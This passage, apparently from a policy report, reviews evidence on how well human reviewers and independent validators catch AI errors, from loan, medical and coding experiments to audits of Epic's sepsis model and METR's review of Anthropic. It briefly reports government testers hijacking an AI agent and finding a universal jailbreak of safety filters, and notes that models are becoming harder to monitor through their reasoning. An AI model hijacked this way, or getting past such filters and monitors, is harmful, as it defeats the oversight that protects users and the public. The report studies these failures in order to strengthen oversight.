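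Supporters of outside validation should accept Escher, Banovic and Green's criticism and change the requirement to meet it. Kalkar and colleagues would oblige developers to share information with an IVO that evaluates a deployed system. A public agency could go further and refuse to buy software that cannot export a complete record of its decisions. Independent researchers can sometimes get good data from a public system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a working public employment service using five years of real decision data. Where the records don't exist, a validator can at least report that the evidence is insufficient, and the agency would then have to justify using the system anyway.

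The question has come up again in Michigan, which uses AI to process applications for food assistance, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

### What would change each camp's mind

People in these debates rarely say what evidence would make them change position, but their arguments imply some answers.

People who think human oversight and the developer's own testing are sufficient should reconsider if reviewers with enough training, time and authority still let serious errors through, or if outsiders keep finding grave faults in systems that developers had cleared. Some of their objections could also become outdated. CCIA and SIIA asked whether qualified auditors and usable standards exist, so once both do, the two groups would need a different reason to oppose a mandate.

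The case for a separate internal team depends on the team having real influence. That case would be stronger if such teams at AI companies had a record of delaying launches against managers' wishes, and weaker if boards usually overruled them. Researchers could also test whether outsiders add anything by planting known faults in a system, giving an internal team and an outside validator the same data and time, and counting the faults that only the outsider found.

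If that number were small, supporters of outside validation would have much less reason to want a legal mandate. They should also drop their support for one if validated systems caused as much harm as comparable unvalidated ones, or if deployers cut their own testing by more than the outside check added. Critics who fear false assurance, such as Scholl, would presumably want to see auditors fail important products, publish the results and still get hired.

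## How often human overseers catch errors

In most experiments, people who review an AI system's output miss a large share of its errors, even when they have relevant training and experience. They do better when they have information the system lacks or a cue about which outputs to doubt.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared what policies expect of overseers with research on what people can do. Of 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can technically comply with by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stressed an official's freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful". Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight worked.

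The research Green reviewed suggests that people both accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may have good reasons to be more cautious than an algorithm, but those reasons would not explain the racial difference.

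Green concluded that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Otherwise, the presence of a reviewer could make a faulty system look acceptable and leave a junior employee to take the blame for its errors.

### Whether a reviewer improves on the system alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early attempt to pool the evidence. It covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the loan officers do at the invented bank.

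The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

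In one experiment, adding people to an AI lowered its accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, people therefore changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, so people removed a net 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

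Later work partly supports the 2024 result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so the overall result may have depended heavily on older systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis of generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

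These averages mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and they do not measure how many errors people catch. They also vary too much between experiments to predict what would happen at a particular lending desk. But they show that adding a reviewer can make decisions less accurate, a possibility that policies on human oversight seldom consider.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed arithmetic task and decide how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. They used the results to build AI systems that predicted who would make a good employee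 or borrower.

They then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how an applicant they chose had performed. One group worked without AI. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. They told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

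The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men, and its advice also made them less favourable to Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The reviewers did not follow either system blindly. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they overrode it so often that the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Many of these overrides were needless, and the reviewers still let the discrimination through.

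Participants had only a few euros at stake, and a loan officer with a career to protect might take more care. But the experiment also lacked some real workplace pressures. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

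### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

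Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, while those offered faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, and the second group did so 76.1% of the time. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group was right in about 62% of the faulty ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers may have come from doctors who never saw the bad advice.

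The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

Experience gives overseers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%,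 so even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

### Programmers and AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in an hour, and some products ask the user to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of its programming agent approved 97% of these requests. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

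Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could do them little harm. A programmer who might lose a week of work would probably be more careful, though that care might decline after dozens of requests in a day.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that are harder to see. The researchers gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that passed the check. The researchers had warned the programmers that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code, but the programmers found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In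 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so a manager relying on their assessment would have missed most of these defects too.

Displaying an agent's work more clearly may not be enough to help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on three user studies, which found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read a record of an agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that overseeing the most advanced models through their visible reasoning is becoming less reliable.

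### What the loan officers would have to achieve

Suppose the invented bank's lending system gives the wrong recommendation on 1% of its 100,000 applications. That makes 1,000 errors, or about one a week for each of the twenty officers. If the officers catch 30% of them, 700 remain, and if they catch 80%, 200 remain. But the officers will also overturn some of the 99,000 correct recommendations, and each time they will add an error that the system had not made.

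| Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Surviving errors | Needless overrides | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 700 | 99 | 799 |
| 30% | 1% | 700 | 990 | 1,690 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 99 | 299 |
| 80% | 1% | 200 | 990 | 1,190 |

Even if the officers catch 80% of the errors, the bank makes more wrong decisions with them than without them if they needlessly override 1% of the correct recommendations. If they catch 30% of the errors, they must keep needless overrides below about 0.3% to reduce the number of wrong decisions. An officer who reads 5,000 files a year would then correct 15 errors, and more than 15 needless overrides would outnumber those corrections. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment fell far short of that standard, although they were choosing between similar applicants,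 which is harder than deciding most loan files.

Human review helps more when the system makes more errors. If 10,000 of 100,000 recommendations were wrong instead of 1,000, officers who caught 30% of the errors and needlessly overrode 1% of the correct recommendations would remove 3,000 errors and add 900. A bank therefore needs to know its system's error rate to tell whether its officers are helping.

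The table counts all wrong decisions equally, which is unfair to the officers. Refusing a loan to someone who could repay it may do far more harm than a needless delay. The bank could also treat an override as a request for a second opinion instead of a final decision. At 20 minutes each, 990 needless second opinions would take 330 hours, about a fifth of one officer's working year. That is a modest amount of time for catching several hundred errors, provided the second officer decides most of the cases correctly.

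The calculation also leaves out the three-point gap in approval rates. Even an officer who caught 80% of the errors in the table could leave that gap unchanged.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead reviewers to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Green cites research showing that experts make both errors. A loan officer might accept the refusal of the deckhand's application even though the summer deposits are clearly visible, or never open the bank statements because the system had not flagged the file.

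Long runs of correct output make the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar over just a few tasks. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence of how fast attention fades. The first may partly reflect which tasks came next, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty.

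Reviewers can also get so bored that they use AI to do the reviewing. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Careful review takes time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, people said they checked less when in a hurry. If proper checking added five minutes to each loan file, the bank would need more than 8,000 extra hours a year, or about five more officers. A manager who expects AI to cut costs might not agree to hire them.

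Some reviewers can't tell a good output from a bad one, however long they look. At the National Academies workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that users' limited view of how AI systems work hinders good decisions. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check independently. A loan officer can compare a stated income with a bank statement in a minute, but has no comparable way to check a predicted 7% chance of default. Loan officers also don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which makes it hard for them to learn from experience.

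Reviewers may also lose their skill over the years. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their coding as "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all of it. That is one person's impression, and the experiments are too short to measure a slow decline. But they do show why a decline would matter, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If a bank replaces its experienced lenders with people who have only reviewed the system's recommendations, it may lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong.

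### Where overseers do improve results

People catch errors most dependably when they are better at the task than the machine, as with the bird pictures. A person who is worse on average can also catch errors if they have information about a particular case that the system lacks. Green, who is sceptical of human oversight in general, mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. An officer at the invented bank who knows how fishing crews get paid has the same kind of advantage.

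This suggests dividing the work instead of having the officer repeat the system's whole judgement. The system could estimate the risk of default, and the officer could check whether the income figures describe the applicant's real circumstances. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments with some division of labour had better results, both against people alone and against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. In 2024, the same researchers found only three such designs among more than 100 experiments, with a small gain that could have been due to chance.

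People also reject more when a decision depends on their own knowledge. The Anthropic users who approved 97% of single actions rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A rejection did not necessarily mean that the plan contained an error, since the user may have changed their mind. Still, a user knows better than anyone what the finished program should do, but may have no strong opinion on a command to delete a temporary folder.

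Warnings about specific outputs can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial in Pakistan, in which 72 AI-trained doctors were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging because doctors in the first trial still made mistakes after 20 hours of training. But the warnings came from other AI models, so they would be less useful for an error that all of the models make.

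The evidence for general explanations of a system's output is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers followed the discriminatory system even though it showed them exactly how it had graded each applicant's gender.

**Selective review** directs reviewers to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the bank's system flags the 10,000 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 600 of the 1,000 errors. Each officer now reads 500 files a year instead of 5,000 and can spend ten times as long on each. If that raises the catch rate from 30% to 80%, the officers correct 480 errors and leave 520. If they also needlessly override 1% of the correct recommendations they read, they add 94 errors, for a total of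 614. Reading every file with a 30% catch rate would leave 1,690.

The weakness is that nobody reads 90,000 of the files. If the system classifies the deckhand as unemployed with high confidence, no officer will see the application. In the EU, the bank would also have to consider the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

A system's accuracy also doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. At the bank's scale, that would be a difference of nearly 10,000 files a year.

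An employer can also **plant known errors** among the real cases. If the bank put two false recommendations into every 100 files, each officer would see about 100 planted errors a year, enough to estimate their catch rate to within roughly five percentage points in a typical year. The bank would remove the planted files before anyone acted on them. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which should help officers stay alert, and it provides the feedback that the professionals in Italy and Germany asked for.

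Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain part of the rise, because every group received feedback. The programmers' confidence hardly changed, so they had become better at finding defects but not at judging their own work. Planted errors are also limited because the bank can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of.

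### From the laboratory to the workplace

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Errors are also far more common in experiments than in a product a company would be willing to sell. The AI was wrong in three of the doctors' six cases, 12 of the radiologists' last 40 mammograms and four of the programmers' six tasks, whereas the loan officers would see one error in 100 files. If rare errors dull attention, reviewers at work may catch a smaller share of them than the experiments suggest. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, was closer to working conditions in how rarely errors occurred, and it had the lowest catch rate.

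In other ways, reviewers at work are better placed to catch errors than participants in a one-hour study. They may know the customer, ask a colleague or take a day to think, and they have more to lose from a bad decision. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to test may not represent those organisations use.

Some field evidence is more reassuring than the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors kept using their own judgement, though it could also mean that they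 largely ignored the chatbot. The comparison did not test how doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

The Allegheny County staff, the London police and the US judges were all studied at work, but only the Allegheny County staff did better than people in laboratories. Few organisations could tell which of these groups their own reviewers resemble, because measuring a catch rate requires some way of finding the errors that reviewers missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. If the same people review the output and judge its quality, the errors they miss will not appear in the organisation's figures.

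## What independent testing finds, and what it cannot show

Outside tests can find errors that an organisation's own reviewers miss. Outside testers have found some widely used systems to be much worse than their developers reported. They have also confirmed developers' conclusions and made mistakes of their own. Even a careful outside test proves less than people tend to assume about rare failures, or about a model that its developer has since replaced.

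### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic, whose medical-records software many US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

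Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

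Timing seems to explain much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. Epic may therefore have calculated its figure correctly. But hospitals buy the model for early warning, and a score that rises after sepsis has begun provides little of it.

Later validators disagreed. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside studies of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Some of that spread may come from method, since many researchers judge the model by each patient's highest score instead of by every score it produces. A hospital's opinion of the product could have depended on which study it read. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally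 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the results for five of Epic's tools, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. Overall, the tools did worse in outside studies than in Epic's figures, and their performance varied widely between studies.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the researchers also found that staff received a great many alerts, most of them false.

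A model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a good model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. Staff would get 24 correct alerts and about 146 false ones. A nurse could be right to call the product a nuisance even if the AUC its developer advertises is accurate.

### Recalled devices and hijacked agents

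Outside testing of medical AI is far from routine. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial.

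The study does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Some recalls concern faults that a clinical trial might never reveal, and a widely used device gives people more chances to notice a problem. But diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause, and a trial on real patients is good at finding such errors.

Government testers have found security flaws in products from companies with large security teams. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can operate a computer and use websites for a user. The US government's CAISI found two flaws in it that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one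 business day.

Anthropic described a similar case in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Before it released models such as Claude Opus 4, it let US and UK government testers attack the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that got a wide range of forbidden requests past the filters, and Anthropic redesigned the filters because a patch would not have been enough. Both accounts come from the companies, which have less reason to publicise flaws they left unfixed.

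### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

A case from November 2026 concerns the speed of AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

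Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version, which Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

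The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but Anthropic's threshold was 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate for October, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty.

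The August and October figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic's covered AI's effect on its research, while METR's covered all progress, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR worked from benchmark scores, internal records and interviews that Anthropic provided, and did not run the unreleased models itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore got a second interpretation of Anthropic's data, which is weaker evidence than a second measurement. It was still useful because the public summary had left out how close the private estimate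 was to the threshold.

Other outside reviews are even more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can spot bad arguments but is unlikely to detect false numbers.

### When the outside check agrees, or gets it wrong

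In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report supported it, because the staff survey behind it was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. The review did not change the verdict on the model, but readers who meant to rely on the next such survey could learn a good deal from it.

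Insiders also find problems that an outside test would probably miss. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against helping people build biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An outsider testing the public product would presumably have found the filters working.

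One of the best-known outside audits of an algorithm contained a mistake. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Its two-year dataset therefore contained too many reoffenders, about 45% instead of 36%. The mistake did not change the error rates behind ProPublica's main finding on race, but it distorted other measures. Many researchers had already used the dataset. Barenstein could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published its data, which commercial auditors rarely do.

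Outsiders can also underestimate a risk. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Without the inside data, the team might have kept that view.

### When a second check adds protection

These cases can't show how often outside testing helps, because people tend to write up the striking ones. A little probability theory does show what the answer depends on. Suppose the invented bank's own testers miss a serious fault with probability *a*, and outside validators miss it with probability *b*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *ab*. Usually the misses are related, since some faults are hard for anyone to spot. If *r* is the correlation between the misses, then

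P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use this formula to analyse audits of AI agents. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, the bank's testers alone would miss 300 out of 1,000 serious faults. Adding the outsiders cuts that to 60 if the misses are unrelated (*r* = 0) and to about 150 if the correlation is 0.5.

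With these two rates, the correlation cannot go above about 0.76. At that point the bank's testers miss every fault that the outsiders miss, and 200 faults get through, as many as if the outsiders had worked alone. The outsiders still help, but only because they catch more faults than the bank's testers do.

A validator can therefore help by being better than the first team or by missing different faults. Suppose the bank instead hired validators who miss half of all faults, but whose misses are unrelated to its own testers'. The two checks together would miss 15%, about the same as with the much better validators at a correlation of 0.5. Human reviewers in experiments often miss more than half of an AI system's errors, but they may still be worth having where they know something the testers don't.

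Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separate teams make independent errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance. The programmers had not copied each other, so they most likely found the same parts of the problem hard.

### An auditor that runs on the same model

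Companies have begun to use AI agents to check other AI agents, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Suppose the developer rebuilds the lending system around a language model that reads bank statements, and the bank hires an outside firm whose auditing agent runs on the same model. If the model mistakes the deckhand's eight months without income for unemployment, the auditing agent will probably approve the decision to refuse the loan, even if the firm has no financial tie to the developer.

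AI companies already do something close to this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Such a review may well catch errors in the argument, but it would be weak evidence against a fault that affects Claude's own judgement.

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a simple yes or no is too crude a description of an auditor's independence. They grade it from 0 to 3 on three scales:

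| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and safeguards | Anyone, since it is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or AI provider, who controls the logs |
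| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the event, because outsiders witness signed records |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, with fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Nobody, short of breaking into the secure hardware that makes the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it used the audited company's model and relied on the system's account of itself. IEEE's older scheme, which covers technical, managerial and financial independence, overlaps with much of this one, but it was written without AI auditors in mind.

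Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate what share of the faults an agent has missed would be reported under different arrangements. In one, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of the auditing agent's misses share a cause with the audited agent's, and that the team reports 60% of what its agent finds. Of the faults the audited agent missed, the auditing agent then catches about 10% and the team reports 5.9%. The team would find none of the faults that leave no trace in ordinary logs, such as an operator rewriting the record afterwards.

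Other arrangements do better in the model. An outside firm that uses AI from the same family as the system it audits, with tamper-evident records, reports 8.9% of the faults in its worst category. An internal team that uses different AI, fixed checks and secure records reports 51.6% in its worst category. If real audits produced similar numbers, the case for internal validation would be considerably stronger, because the technology validators use would matter more than who employs them.

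These figures depend on assumptions, however, as Ghanem and Al-Bander stress. Nobody has measured what share of an AI auditor's misses have the same cause as the audited system's. Varying two of the assumptions within plausible limits changes the 5.9% figure to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%. The model also leaves out false alarms and any testing that the human auditors do, which might be most of the work at a good firm.

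A study of nine AI judges from seven model families found that together they carried about as much information as two independent judges. By the standard formula, *n* judges with correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.44 here. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this figure as a measured input when they estimate what an auditor gains from another vendor's model. But those judges were grading text, and an auditor looking for faults might do better or worse.

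An outsider also corrected part of the analysis. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model implies that adding auditors of the same kind stops helping after three or four, because some faults get past all of them. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of auditors cannot show this. With the same pairwise correlation, nine auditors might all miss 4.6% of faults or only 0.9%, depending on why their misses coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe the higher figure as an upper limit.

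### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a validator runs a system *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this threshold the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. A validator needs about 30,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. If the invented bank's validators checked 3,000 past applications and found no serious errors, the system could still be making 100 a year across its 100,000 applications.

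Testing is therefore much better at showing that a system is bad than that it is safe. Wong and colleagues needed only one hospital's records to establish that Epic's model missed most sepsis cases there. But only about 2,500 of the patients had sepsis, so a study of that size could not have shown that a model misses fewer than one case in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. A validator can easily produce 30,000 test questions by rewording 300 basic ones a hundred times each. But if the rewordings of a question nearly always succeed or fail together, the test provides little more information than 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Readers could not detect this from a test report that gives only the total number of questions.

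Someone also has to judge each result. If an expert needed an hour for each one, judging 30,000 trials would take about 17 working years. An automated grader would be much cheaper, but if it missed one failure in five, the validator would need 37,500 trials with no detected failures to support the same claim.

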